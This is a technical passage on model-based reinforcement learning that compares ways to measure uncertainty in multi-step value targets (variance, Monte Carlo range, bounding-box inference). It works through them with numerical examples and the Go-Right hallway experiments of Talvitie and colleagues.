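1SPV adds variances across variables, which treats their errors as independent. Suppose the value of a state depends on the gap between a robot and a moving door, and the model predicts each position with a variance of 1, so 1SPV is 2. The variance of the gap is also 2 if the two errors are independent, but it is 0 if they are always equal and 4 if they are always equal and opposite.

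Talvitie and colleagues point out that adding variances over steps has no theoretical basis. It just reflects the intuition that early uncertainty should make later predictions uncertain too. For example, if each step multiplies the state by $c$ and adds noise with a variance of 1, the state's variance after three steps is $1 + c^2 + c^4$. This is about 1.3 for $c = 0.5$ and 21 for $c = 2$, while 1SPV gives 3 for both.

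The underlying problem is that 1SPV measures uncertainty about states rather than about the targets the agent learns from. In the hallway, the unpredictable status light keeps 1SPV high at every step, even where the light hardly affects the values, and the agent performed about as well as Q-learning.

Monte Carlo target variance (MCTV) measures the targets directly. After each real step, the agent samples $k$ independent rollouts from a sampling model, all starting from the same real transition. This gives $k$ targets $\hat\rho_i^1,\dots,\hat\rho_i^k$ at each horizon $i$. The agent uses their average $\bar\rho_i$ as the target for that horizon and their sample variance as its uncertainty:

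$$u_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\hat\rho_i^j-\bar\rho_i\big)^2.$$

For example, targets of 8, 8, 8 and −1 have an average of 5.75 and a variance of 20.25. A flickering light that affects neither the rewards nor $\hat q$ doesn't change the targets, so it adds nothing to the variance. The rollouts also show whether errors grow or shrink from step to step, so MCTV doesn't need a separate rule for adding them up. It still depends on how the model samples, however. Talvitie and colleagues' model draws each state variable separately, so it leaves out any correlation between variables within a step.

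Unlike STEVE's variance across ensemble members, MCTV can reveal an error that every member would share, because a model that represents its misfit as noise will produce varied rollouts. However, MCTV's variance estimate has sampling error. If the targets are normally distributed, the standard error of the sample variance is about 47% of the true variance with 10 rollouts and 23% with 40.

### What a range leaves out

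The best argument for variance is that it accounts for how likely each outcome is. Suppose a rollout gives a target of 8, except that with probability $p$ the robot slips and the target is −2. The range of possible targets is 10 for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. The variance is $100p(1-p)$, which is 25 if the robot slips half the time and about 0.1 if it slips once in a thousand tries. In the second case the average target is 7.99, so the prediction is almost as good as if slipping were impossible. With variance and $\tau = 1$, the softmin gives the target almost no weight in the first case and about 90% of the weight of the one-step target in the second. With the range, both cases get the same weight at any temperature, so a one-in-a-thousand slip can rule out a useful prediction.

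The range is also infinite for common models such as a normal distribution, which gives every outcome some probability. Talvitie and colleagues suggest replacing the maximum and minimum there with a very high and a very low quantile, but quantiles depend on the model's probabilities. They also acknowledge that bounds can overestimate uncertainty, and that Monte Carlo estimates with enough samples can be more precise.

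When the probabilities are accurate, using them can help a great deal. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) uses the predicted mean and variance to calculate the expected value of the next state exactly, without sampling. Its value function is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, and the average height of a bump under a normal distribution has a simple formula. For a one-dimensional bump of height 1 and width 1, and a prediction centred on its peak with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected height is $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. A variance of 3 therefore cuts the value from 1 to 0.5, while an agent that used only the predicted mean would still calculate a value of 1.

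Sharma and Precup tested this on swinging up a pendulum with noisy observations, using ten seeds. The exact calculation learned faster and reached higher returns than versions that averaged 4 or 16 samples, and the version that used only the mean did much worse. About 68% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, as expected for a normal distribution. But they chose normally distributed noise to match their model and didn't use multi-step rollouts. Their result supports using a model's probabilities when they are right, but it doesn't test a model that is too simple for its environment.

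### Whether training produces the right variance

The derivation above shows which variance minimizes the loss, but training may not reach it. In the gradient of the loss, each example's error in the mean is divided by its predicted variance, so an example with a variance of 1 has a hundredth of the influence, per unit of error, of one with a variance of 0.01. If the network predicts a high variance for an example early on, it may never learn to fit that example, and the high variance then becomes accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli et al., 2022) traces such problems to the log-likelihood loss and proposes $\beta$-NLL, which restores some of the lost influence by multiplying each example's loss by its predicted variance raised to the power $\beta$. This failure is relatively mild for selective planning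 because the agent still avoids the bad predictions, though it gives up predictions that the model could have learned to make well.

Very large networks can fail in the opposite and more dangerous direction, by predicting too little variance. A network that can memorize its training data has almost no error on it, so the loss drives the predicted variance toward zero, even if the network will be wrong on new data. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found that several existing methods worked well when their variance was recalibrated on held-out data, but gave extremely poor uncertainty estimates otherwise. They generally did not see the optimization problems that earlier work had reported. Their method trains the mean first, then uses the network's internal layers to fit a simple variance output to held-out data. It performed at least as well as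 training both together. Abbas and colleagues' small Acrobot models had little capacity to memorize, so their success with learned variance may not carry over to large models.

Some model-based agents, such as the game-playing algorithm MuZero, train their models to predict values accurately instead of reproducing whole states. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that such losses, when computed from samples of a stochastic model, favour models with too little variance. The expected loss contains the squared error in the average value plus the variance of the model's sampled values, so training penalizes the model's uncertainty even when it is correct.

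This can make the prediction wrong as well as overconfident. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the model predicts 10 with probability $q$. A sampled prediction and a real outcome differ with probability $0.3 + 0.4q$, and the squared difference is then 100, so the expected loss is $30 + 40q$. The loss is lowest at $q = 0$, where the model always predicts 0 although the true average is 3. The target variance is then zero, so MCTV would give full trust to a wrong prediction.

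Voelcker and colleagues propose correcting the loss by sampling the model at least twice, estimating the variance of the sampled values and subtracting it. In the example, this subtracts $100q(1-q)$ and leaves $30 - 60q + 100q^2$, which is lowest at the correct probability of 0.3. On small, randomly generated decision problems, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid tasks but made less difference on simulated dog tasks.

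"Calibrated" here means that minimizing the loss gives the correct average value, which is weaker than giving correct probabilities. A model that always predicted a state worth 3 would do as well on the corrected loss as one that predicted a state worth 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, but the first model's target variance would be 0 and the second's would be 21. In the humanoid and dog experiments, Voelcker and colleagues added a likelihood loss on the predicted next state, which links the variance directly to the data.

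## The case for measuring the range of possible updates

MCTV measures the spread of TD targets instead of predicted states, and it expresses that spread as a variance. An agent could make either choice without the other. Talvitie and colleagues also argue for measuring targets, but replace the variance with the range, which is the largest possible target minus the smallest.

The range is the main example of a distribution-insensitive estimate, one that depends on which outcomes the model considers possible and not on their probabilities. Let $\mathcal{T}_i$ be the set of TD targets at horizon $i$ to which the model gives any chance at all. The uncertainty is then

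$$u_i = \max \mathcal{T}_i - \min \mathcal{T}_i .$$

If the model shifts probability from one possible outcome to another, $\mathcal{T}_i$ stays the same, and so does $u_i$. Distribution-insensitive inference means working out such an estimate for a whole rollout. The two choices give four kinds of measure:

| | Variance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Of predicted states** | 1SPV | One-step predicted range (1SPR) |
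| **Of TD targets** | MCTV | MCTR and BBI |

1SPR adds up the predicted ranges of the state variables and the reward. Talvitie and colleagues included it for comparison, and it did no better than 1SPV in the hallway. Using ranges therefore helps little if the agent measures the range of the wrong quantity.

### Only some errors reach the update

A model can be wrong about many things that make no difference to the agent. Wang, Fan and Huang measured how much this affects planning in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026). Their agent has 60 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two moving distractors.

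Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding noise to the true dynamics, with separate amounts for the relevant and the irrelevant variables, and they trained seven more from data. A standard planner then used each model to choose actions. They compared its success rate with two measures of the model's error over ten-step rollouts. Total error counts all twelve variables equally. Decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE) weights each variable $j$ by $w_j$, which is zero for the irrelevant ones:

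$$\mathrm{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

$H$ is the length of the rollout, and the weights add up to 1. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE, where −1 would mean that success always rose as error fell. Two of the models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner succeeded in 97% of episodes with one, which had noise only on irrelevant variables, and in 37% with the other.

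Part of this result is true by construction, because the planner reads only the six relevant variables and noise on the others could not have hurt it. The correlations also come mainly from the models with added noise, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven learned models. But the experiment shows that total error can be very misleading, and 1SPV is similar to total error because it adds up the uncertainty of every variable, relevant or not.

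One remedy would be to give the agent a list of the variables that matter, but the right list depends on the task. In a second task on the same grid, the colour determines which of two goals is safe. Noise on the colour was harmless in the original task but cut the success rate to 82% in this one. Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate relevance from data, by resampling one variable at a time and recording how much a learned value function changed. About 40% of the resulting weight fell on irrelevant variables, and DRPE then predicted success no better than total error did. When they added a single irrelevant variable to the list of relevant ones, DRPE's correlation with success across the 48 noisy models weakened from −0.98 to −0.45.

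An agent that measures TD targets doesn't need a list of relevant variables, because errors in irrelevant variables don't change the targets, and neither do errors too small to matter. In the grid experiment, the planner rounds positions to whole cells. Success stayed at 97% with noise of 0.1 cells per step on the relevant variables, then fell to 85% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.35. The study's closest counterpart to target error is the squared difference between the optimal values of the predicted and true states. Its correlation with success across the 48 noisy models was −0.98, the same as for DRPE with the correct list.

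That measure used exact optimal values, while a learning agent has only $\hat q$, which may depend on the wrong variables. This is less of a problem for $u_i$, because the target uses the same $\hat q$. If $\hat q$ wrongly depends on the colour, a wrong prediction of the colour changes the target, so the agent should count it. If $\hat q$ doesn't yet depend on the key, a wrong prediction about the key can't yet change the last term of the target. A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues compare predictions with what really happened, whereas a planning agent must estimate the error in advance. Their results therefore support measuring targets, but they don't favour either variance or range.

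One of their failures suggests why an average can miss a serious error. A network trained on 12,000 random transitions had small average errors on every variable, yet the planner never reached the goal with it. The random data contained few pickups of the key. At a pickup, the network predicted 0.19 for the variable that shows whether the agent is carrying the key, and the planner treats anything below 0.5 as "not carrying". Suppose 0.19 was the frequency of pickups among transitions the network couldn't tell apart. A well-fitted variance would then be 0.15 and the range would be 1, compared with an actual error of 0.81 at the pickup.

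### Why the predicted probabilities may mean little

The argument for variance relied on a rollout whose target is 8, or −2 if the robot slips. If the robot slips at random, once in a thousand tries, the prediction is nearly safe, and its low variance of about 0.1 reflects that.

Now suppose that the robot slips whenever the floor is wet, that the model has no input for wetness, and that the floor was wet on one in a thousand of the robot's past visits. The best such model makes the same prediction as before, which is 8 with a probability of 99.9% and −2 otherwise. The value 8 is correct whenever the floor is dry and wrong by 10 whenever it is wet. The variance of 0.1 gives little warning of this error, but the range is 10 whether the floor is wet or dry. After a week of rain, the robot could make hundreds of bad updates before the new data changed the model's probabilities much.

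The 0.1% probability describes the robot's history, not its present situation. Talvitie and colleagues argue more generally that when a model is inadequate for a deterministic environment, its predicted variance is a symptom of poor fit and doesn't estimate any real probability. The size of the variance depends on the model's structure and on how often each transition occurs in the data, which depends on how the agent behaves. If the robot starts to avoid the spot on rainy days, its data will contain fewer slips and the predicted variance will fall, even though the model is still just as wrong about wet floors.

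An agent could lower the temperature $\tau$ until even a tiny variance counted as a warning, but that would also rule out predictions whose likely outcomes differ slightly and harmlessly. The wet-floor example has the same variance as two equally likely targets only 0.63 apart.

### Estimating the range from samples

The simplest way to estimate the range is to reuse the rollouts from MCTV. Monte Carlo target range (MCTR) draws $k$ rollouts from a sampling model and sets

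$$u_i = \max_j \hat\rho_i^j - \min_j \hat\rho_i^j .$$

As in MCTV, the agent's target is the average of the sampled targets. Sampled targets of 8, 8, 8 and −1 have a range of 9. If one of the 8s becomes −1, the range is still 9, but the sample variance rises from 20.25 to 27.

MCTR ignores how often an outcome appears among the samples, but the outcome has to appear at least once to affect the estimate. An outcome with probability $p$ appears at least once in $k$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. If the robot slips on one try in ten, ten rollouts include a slip 65% of the time, and forty rollouts 98.5% of the time. If it slips once in a thousand tries, the figures are 1% and 4%, and the agent would need about 3,000 rollouts after every real step for a 95% chance of including a slip. When no rollout includes a slip, the estimated range in this example is zero, so the target gets as much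 weight as the one-step target at any temperature.

MCTR often underestimates the true range of the model's targets and never overestimates it, because the sampled targets all fall within that range but may not include its extremes. Sample variance is also noisy, but it is correct on average.

With some models, MCTR depends on the predicted probabilities almost as much as MCTV does. If the targets follow a normal distribution, for example, the sampled range averages about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 rollouts and 4.3 with 40, so halving the predicted standard deviation halves the average range. MCTR is therefore a distribution-insensitive measure that the agent estimates in a distribution-sensitive way. Talvitie and colleagues saw this in a harder version of the hallway, where some sets of rollouts missed the highest or lowest possible target.

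### Bounding-box inference, step by step

Bounding-box inference (BBI) calculates bounds on the targets instead of searching for the extremes by sampling. A bounding box $B$ gives a minimum and a maximum for each state variable, such as a position between 3 and 4 and a brightness between 0 and 10, and represents every state within those limits.

The rollout starts from the real state $s_{t+1}$, treated as a box of zero size. At each simulated step, the model takes a box and a set of actions. It returns lower and upper bounds on the reward, $\underline r$ and $\overline r$, and a new box that should contain every state that could follow. The new box has to cover uncertainty about both the current state and what happens next, so even a box of zero size can lead to a wide one.

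To choose actions inside a box, the agent first finds the highest and lowest value that $\hat q$ gives each action there:

$$\overline q(B,a) = \max_{s\in B}\hat q(s,a), \qquad \underline q(B,a) = \min_{s\in B}\hat q(s,a).$$

It then bounds the value of acting greedily:

$$\overline v(B) = \max_a \overline q(B,a), \qquad \underline v(B) = \max_a \underline q(B,a).$$

The lower bound also takes a maximum over actions because the greedy agent picks the best action for whichever state it is in. Whatever that state is, the action with the highest lower bound is worth at least $\underline v(B)$, and the greedy action is worth at least as much as that action.

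Suppose the values of three actions lie in the ranges [1, 3], [2, 2.5] and [0, 1.5] across the box. The upper bound on the greedy value is the largest of 3, 2.5 and 1.5, which is 3. The lower bound is the largest of 1, 2 and 0, which is 2.

The agent keeps every action that could be greedy somewhere in the box:

$$A(B) = \{a : \overline q(B,a) \ge \underline v(B)\}.$$

In the example, the third action is never worth more than 1.5, while the second is always worth at least 2, so the agent can rule out the third. The other two remain because the first may be worth 3 or only 1, so the agent can't tell which is better without knowing the state. The model then takes the box and both remaining actions, and returns a box that covers the outcomes of either.

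Once the rollout has reached horizon $i$, the upper bound on the TD target is

$$\overline\rho_i = r_{t+1} + \sum_{j=2}^{i}\gamma^{j-1}\,\overline r_{t+j} + \gamma^{i}\,\overline v(B_{t+i}).$$

The lower bound $\underline\rho_i$ has the same form, with $\underline r$ and $\underline v$, and the uncertainty is $u_i = \overline\rho_i - \underline\rho_i$. (In both the preprint and the journal version, Talvitie and colleagues print the last discount as $\gamma^{t+i}$. This doesn't match the MVE target, which has $\gamma^i$. It would also make $u_i$ depend on the time of day, so to speak: with $\gamma = 0.9$, uncertainty about the final value would almost vanish after 100 real steps.)

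The real reward is the same in both bounds, so it cancels:

$$u_i = \sum_{j=2}^{i}\gamma^{j-1}\big(\overline r_{t+j}-\underline r_{t+j}\big) + \gamma^{i}\big(\overline v(B_{t+i})-\underline v(B_{t+i})\big).$$

For $i = 1$ the sum is empty and the box has zero size, which gives $u_1 = 0$, as selective MVE requires.

To continue the example, let the real reward be −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the model bounds the next reward between −1 and 0. The box with the three actions is the one the rollout reaches after this simulated step. The bounds on the two-step target are

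$$\overline\rho_2 = -1 + 0.9\times 0 + 0.81\times 3 = 1.43,$$
$$\underline\rho_2 = -1 + 0.9\times(-1) + 0.81\times 2 = -0.28,$$

so $u_2$ is 1.71. With $\tau = 1$ and a maximum horizon of 2, the softmin gives the two-step target about 15% of the weight and the one-step target 85%. Suppose the rollout goes one step further, the two remaining actions lead to a reward between −1 and 2, and the greedy value in the next box lies between 1 and 4. Then $u_3$ is 5.52, and the three-step target gets only 0.3% of the weight.

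BBI needs one rollout of boxes where MCTR needs $k$ rollouts of single states, and its result doesn't depend on which outcomes a sample includes. However, its bounds can be wider than the true range, because BBI allows every variable and the reward to reach their extremes independently.

### Bounds for the weight, an average for the target

The agent uses these bounds only to decide how far to trust a target, which it computes from an ordinary rollout of an expectation model. In the example, suppose the expectation model predicts a reward of −0.5 and a state with a greedy value of 2.4. The two-step target is then $-1 - 0.45 + 1.94 = 0.49$. If the one-step target is 0.35, the weighted average is 0.37, and the agent moves its value estimate toward 0.37.

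An agent that planned for the worst case would move toward the lower bound of −0.28 instead. It would learn to avoid actions with uncertain outcomes, which is the aim of robust planning. BBI has no built-in bias against such actions. Possible targets of 8 and 30 give the same uncertainty as possible targets of 8 and −14, and in both cases the agent shifts weight to the one-step target, which could be higher or lower than the model's.

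If the boxes are correct, the bounds provide information about the target's error, even though the bounds and the target come from different calculations. An average lies between the minimum and the maximum, so the expectation model's prediction falls inside the box even if it is a state that could never occur. In the hallway, the impossible brightness of one third lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds on $\hat q$ include the arbitrary value that $\hat q$ returns for it. The greedy action in the predicted state also belongs to $A(B)$, so the same argument applies at the next step, and the expectation model's target $\hat\rho_i$ lies between $\underline\rho_i$ and $\overline\rho_i$.

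Now let $\rho_i^*$ be the target that the agent would get from perfect predictions with the same $\hat q$, averaged over outcomes if the environment is random. If every box contains what could really happen, $\rho_i^*$ lies between the same bounds. Two numbers in an interval of width $u_i$ can't differ by more than $u_i$, so

$$|\hat\rho_i - \rho_i^*| \le u_i .$$

A variance gives no such limit. In the wet-floor example, the variance was 0.1 while the error was 10. But the boxes give a valid limit only if they contain the real outcomes, and a learned model's boxes can be too small, particularly for inputs unlike its training data. Even conformal prediction, a method that sets bounds from past errors, normally requires new cases to resemble old ones.

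### Why err on the side of caution

When an agent has only rough bounds, they may be too wide or too narrow. If they are too wide, the agent uses the model less than it could, and at worst it falls back on Q-learning. Talvitie and colleagues prefer that risk to bounds that are too narrow, because wrong predictions can then corrupt what the agent learns.

Corruption is worse partly because a wrong value feeds into later targets and rollouts. Real experience can correct the damage, but only if the agent still visits the affected states. An agent that has wrongly learned to avoid the prize at the end of the hallway may rarely reach it again.

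The strength of the argument depends on how well Q-learning would do on its own. Where real experience is easy to collect, falling back on Q-learning does little harm. But on a physical robot, each wasted prediction means more real steps. On the hardest tasks in the STEVE experiments, an agent too cautious to use its model would have learned as little as the model-free baseline did.

Overestimating ranges unevenly can also lead the agent to use bad predictions. If all the ranges are too wide by the same factor, a higher temperature makes up for it. But suppose that loose bounds assign a range of 5 to both a good prediction, whose true range is 0.1, and a bad one, whose true range is 5. At $\tau = 1$, each gets less than 1% of the weight of the one-step target. At $\tau = 10$, each gets 61%. No temperature lets the agent use the good prediction without the bad one. The agent can still avoid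 harm at a low temperature, but because the bounds are loose, it then loses the benefit of planning where the model is good.

### When the range comes from real chance

The main objection to the range is that it can be wide even when the model is good. Suppose the robot on the ice slides left half the time, giving a target of 10, and right half the time, giving a target of 0. Even a perfect model then has a range of 10. The learned variance of Abbas and colleagues has the same problem, since it also responds to real noise, but the problem is worse for BBI because rare outcomes widen the range as much as common ones.

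On the ice, a correct sampling model would give an average target of about 5, which is what the agent should learn from. With MCTR and $\tau = 1$, the agent would give this target almost no weight. If chance affects the outcome of most actions, such an agent loses nearly all the benefit of a perfect model and learns about as fast as Q-learning.

A partial answer for BBI is that its targets come from an expectation model. When such a model averages over random outcomes, as with the position inside the pillar, a wide range is a good reason to distrust the model's targets, whatever causes the range. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. An action leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In state 2, action A earns 0 and action B earns −5, and in state 3 these rewards are swapped. The agent can see which state it has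 reached, so it can always earn 0. But an expectation model predicts a state halfway between the two. If $\hat q$ is linear in the state's features, both actions have an estimated value of −2.5 there, so the model's target is −2.5 instead of 0.

The error arises because the agent takes the maximum of the average values, while the correct target is the average of the maximum values:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat q(s',a)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat q(s',a)\big].$$

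In this problem, Q-learning found the best policy, but an agent that updated action values with a learned expectation model did not. Kudashkina and colleagues got a similar result in a corridor of nine cells where each move went the wrong way a third of the time. Planning with the true model and action values performed as well as Q-learning there, so the failure came from using an expectation model to update action values.

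BBI would detect the danger in the small example. In a box that contains both states, the value of each action ranges from −5 to 0, so the greedy value also lies between −5 and 0, and the uncertainty is 5 before discounting. With a correct sampling model and correct action values, MCTR would return zero because every rollout earns 0. Zero is also correct, since the average of the sampled targets is correct. The two measures give different results for the same random event, but each result is right for the model that supplies that measure's targets.

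This answer doesn't cover every kind of randomness. Rewards are added into the target, so predicting the average reward is enough. If a machine pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, a predicted reward of 5 is right, but BBI still counts the full spread of 10, apart from discounting. The same is true of random states if one action is best throughout the box and its value is linear in the variables the model predicts.

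Some methods rely on that kind of linearity. *Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) restricts the value function to be linear in the state features, so that expectation models can be used to evaluate a policy in any random environment. Kudashkina and colleagues extend this to finding a good policy, provided that planning updates state values instead of action values. In such a planner, a wide range caused by chance would be a false alarm. Talvitie and colleagues tested agents that update action values. The agents store these values in a table in the hallway and calculate them from a large set of on/off features in Acrobot. Neither set of values is linear in the variables that the model predicts, so the warning usually applies to these agents.

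When Talvitie and colleagues added a variable to Acrobot that jumps to a random value at every step, their BBI agents still learned faster than Q-learning. But that variable is unrelated to the reward, and the hallway and ordinary Acrobot have deterministic dynamics. None of these experiments tests the range of possible updates when the agent's reward depends on chance, which is where the objection is strongest.

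A fuller answer would require a measure that separates chance from ignorance. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes one meant to work even when the model underfits. The method trains a model to predict two independent outcomes for the same input, giving it the first outcome before it predicts the second. If the model's probabilities already match the true ones, the first outcome doesn't improve the second prediction. Any improvement means the model was missing something, and the size of the improvement indicates how much.

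On the ice, seeing one slide to the left tells the model nothing about the next slide. On the wet floor, two tries under the same conditions both end in a slip, so after seeing one slip, the model should raise the probability of another from 0.1% to 100%. More generally, let $z$ stand for the details that the model can't use, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two independent outcomes with the same $z$. Across all the situations that the model treats as identical,

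$$\mathrm{Var}(y_1) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_1\mid z)\big]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(y_1,y_2)}_{\text{misfit}}.$$

With a single outcome from each situation, the agent can estimate only the total variance, but with pairs it can also estimate the covariance, and the rest of the variance is chance. In tests that included navigation with partial observations, Johnson and colleagues found that their method was more accurate than existing techniques at estimating the part of a model's uncertainty that isn't due to chance.

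A planning agent would struggle to collect such pairs. Both tries have to start from the same real situation, including details the model leaves out, such as how wet the floor is. If they share only the model's inputs, most pairs will mix wet and dry floors, and the misfit will look like chance again. A simulator can repeat the step from a saved state, but a robot that has just slipped has moved and would have to recreate the starting situation.

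## Whether predicted probabilities reveal model error

The wet-floor example showed how a model could be badly wrong while its predicted variance stayed tiny. Talvitie and colleagues tested whether this can harm an agent, using the hallway from the earlier sections, which they call Go-Right. They wrote the models by hand instead of training them, so every model error in these experiments comes from a known limitation and not from a shortage of data.

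### The Go-Right task

The hallway has eleven positions, numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts at 0 and can move left or right. Moving left gives a reward of 0. Moving right gives a reward of -1, even against the wall at position 10, unless the agent has won the prize there. After winning it, the agent receives 3 for each further move right until it leaves position 10.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ten steps to the far end give a discounted reward of −6.51. If the agent wins on arrival and then receives 3 per step, that adds 10.46, for a total return of 3.95. Staying at the left end returns 0. An agent initially learns to go left because the negative rewards come first.

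The agent wins if the status light has a brightness of 10 when the agent enters position 10. The brightness repeats the nine-step sequence 0, 0, 5, 0, 10, 5, 5, 10, 10. Two consecutive readings always determine the next one, but a single reading doesn't narrow it down, because each brightness is followed once by 0, once by 5 and once by 10. A model given only the current reading can therefore do no better than assign each brightness a probability of one third, however much data it has.

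Two prize lights show whether the agent has won. Both are off everywhere except at position 10. After a win they come on together and stay on. After a loss they are both off at first, then light up one at a time in a repeating pattern while the agent stays. A losing agent can step left and come back in for another try, at a cost of 1. (The agent's readings of its position and the lights also carry small random offsets, which change only when the task resets, so the data look continuous.)

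### How the experiments worked

The agent acted at random for 500 steps, then the task reset. Talvitie and colleagues then tested the greedy policy it had learned so far, also for 500 steps. Because the agent acts at random during training, planning doesn't affect the data it collects. An agent with bad value estimates still reaches the prize as often as any other, so real experience keeps correcting those estimates. If the agent chose its own actions, the same model errors could do more damage.

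The agent stored its action values in a table with entries for positions and current light readings. The table left out the previous status reading, as the models did. The maximum horizon was 5 unless stated otherwise.

For each method, Talvitie and colleagues tried several step sizes together with five temperatures from 0.001 to 10, with ten trials per combination. They then ran 50 new trials with the chosen settings. The new trials matter because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this bias, which grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of runs. New trials remove the inflated score, although ten trials may still have picked a setting that isn't really the best. (There is a small inconsistency in the write-up. Talvitie and colleagues list step sizes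 up to 0.2 for this sweep, but some of the selected values are 0.5.)

### Using every prediction

Q-learning learned the good policy of walking right and re-entering the prize location until it won. Plain MVE with a perfect model learned considerably better than Q-learning. With the one-step expectation model, plain MVE never learned to go right.

On entry to position 10, this model predicts a status brightness of 5 and an impossible brightness of one third for each prize light. The value table counts one third as "off", so the prediction falls under the same table entry as a real arrival where the agent has just lost.

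Cutting the horizon to $h = 2$ doesn't fix this. The bad prediction then enters an update only when a real step has put the agent at position 9 and the model simulates the last step. But the two-step target still gets half the weight, and a simplified calculation shows why that is too much. Suppose each entry wins with an independent probability of one third. Moving right from the start is then worth about 0.6, only slightly more than staying put. With plain MVE at $h = 2$, the estimate for moving right settles at about 15.5 instead of 17.4 at position 9, and at about −1.0 instead of 0.6 at the start, so the agent stays where it is. In the actual experiment, the agent with $h = 2$ did only slightly better than the one with $h = 5$.

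The sampling model fails for a different reason. It draws each prize light separately, and each comes on with probability $1/3$, so both come on in only $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$ of draws, but in the environment the agent wins about a third of the time. The sampling model therefore undervalues entering the prize location, and the agents that used it without selection also failed at both horizons.

### Weighting predictions by their uncertainty

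Every uncertainty measure prevented this failure in Go-Right, but not every measure made the model useful. The agent with 1SPV did no better than Q-learning, because the status light dominates the sum of variances. A status light that is equally likely to read 0, 5 or 10 has a variance of 16.7, while each prize light has a variance of 0.22 on entry to position 10. A simulated step in the middle of the hallway, where the model is harmless, has an uncertainty of 16.7, and the misleading step into position 10 has 17.1, so no temperature lets the agent accept the first and reject the second.

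With MCTV, the variance of the TD targets from sampled rollouts, the agent used the model effectively despite the unpredictable status light, and it did better with 40 rollouts than with 10. MCTR, which takes the range of the same targets, outperformed MCTV at both sample sizes. BBI, which bounds the targets without sampling, performed about as well as MCTR. In the results so far, measuring targets has worked better than measuring states, and the range has worked only modestly better than the variance.

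### Ten prize lights

Talvitie and colleagues then gave the hallway ten prize lights instead of two and called the new version Go-Right-10. The walk, the costs, the prize and the status light stay the same. All ten lights come on together after a win, which still happens on about a third of entries.

The sampling model still draws each light separately, so its probability for all ten coming on is $1/3^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049. Suppose a rollout into position 10 has only two possible targets, one for winning and one for not winning, which differ by $D$. If the model gives winning a probability $p$, the variance of the target is $p(1-p)D^2$.

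| | Go-Right | Go-Right-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Real frequency of winning | about 1/3 | about 1/3 |
| Model's probability of winning | 1/9 | 1/59,049 |
| Error in the average target | $0.22D$ | $0.33D$ |
| Exact variance of the target | $0.099D^2$ | $0.000017D^2$ |
| Exact range of the target | $D$ | $D$ |
| Chance that 10 rollouts all miss the prize | 31% | 99.98% |
| Chance that 40 rollouts all miss the prize | 0.9% | 99.9% |

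The average target gets worse by half, while the variance falls by a factor of more than 5,000. An agent that relies on the variance would therefore trust the model more as its predictions become more misleading.

Both MCTV agents did worse than Q-learning in Go-Right-10. MCTR with 40 rollouts did better than MCTV but still worse than Q-learning, because some sets of rollouts missed the highest or lowest possible target. BBI was unaffected because its box allows every prize light to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it contains the winning state with either two lights or ten.

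A selective agent did worse than Q-learning even though Talvitie and colleagues retuned the temperature for this task, and a low temperature normally lets the agent fall back on Q-learning. But in the two-outcome case, if all of an agent's rollouts miss the prize, it measures an uncertainty of exactly zero, and no temperature helps.

The actual targets in Go-Right-10 have more than two possible outcomes. About 90% of the model's samples on entry show between two and nine lights on, which never happens in the environment. The agent never experiences these states, so their values stay close to their initial values. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) call these hallucinated values. They argue that updating the values of real states toward them misleads the agent, and that the problem can be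 worse with multi-step updates that change only the values of real states. MVE uses this kind of update, so it never corrects the values of impossible states.

Most of these impossible states have nearly the same value, which keeps the variance of the targets low. The other 10% of draws show one light on or none, which are states the agent does reach after a loss. As the agent learns that these states have some value, they add variance, so the exact variance in Go-Right-10 was probably larger than the two-outcome figure. These draws may also explain how MCTR with 40 rollouts detected enough uncertainty to beat MCTV.

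### More samples or a lower temperature

Talvitie and colleagues expect that using more than 40 rollouts would help. But in the two-outcome case, the agent would need about 177,000 rollouts after every real step for a 95% chance of seeing the prize once, compared with 26 in Go-Right. Even unlimited rollouts would only remove the sampling error, and the exact variance is just $0.000017D^2$.

By contrast, MCTR would find the full range of $D$ with enough rollouts, so its failure is a sampling problem, though fixing it would take a lot of computation.

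The other reply is that a small variance can still serve as a warning if the temperature is low enough. If $D = 3$, the exact variance is about 0.00015. At $\tau = 0.001$, the lowest temperature in the sweep, the misleading target's weight before normalization is $e^{-0.15}$, or about 0.86, compared with 1 for the one-step target. If these are the only two targets, the misleading one gets 46% of the total weight. Reducing its weight to 1% of the one-step target's would require a temperature of about 0.00003.

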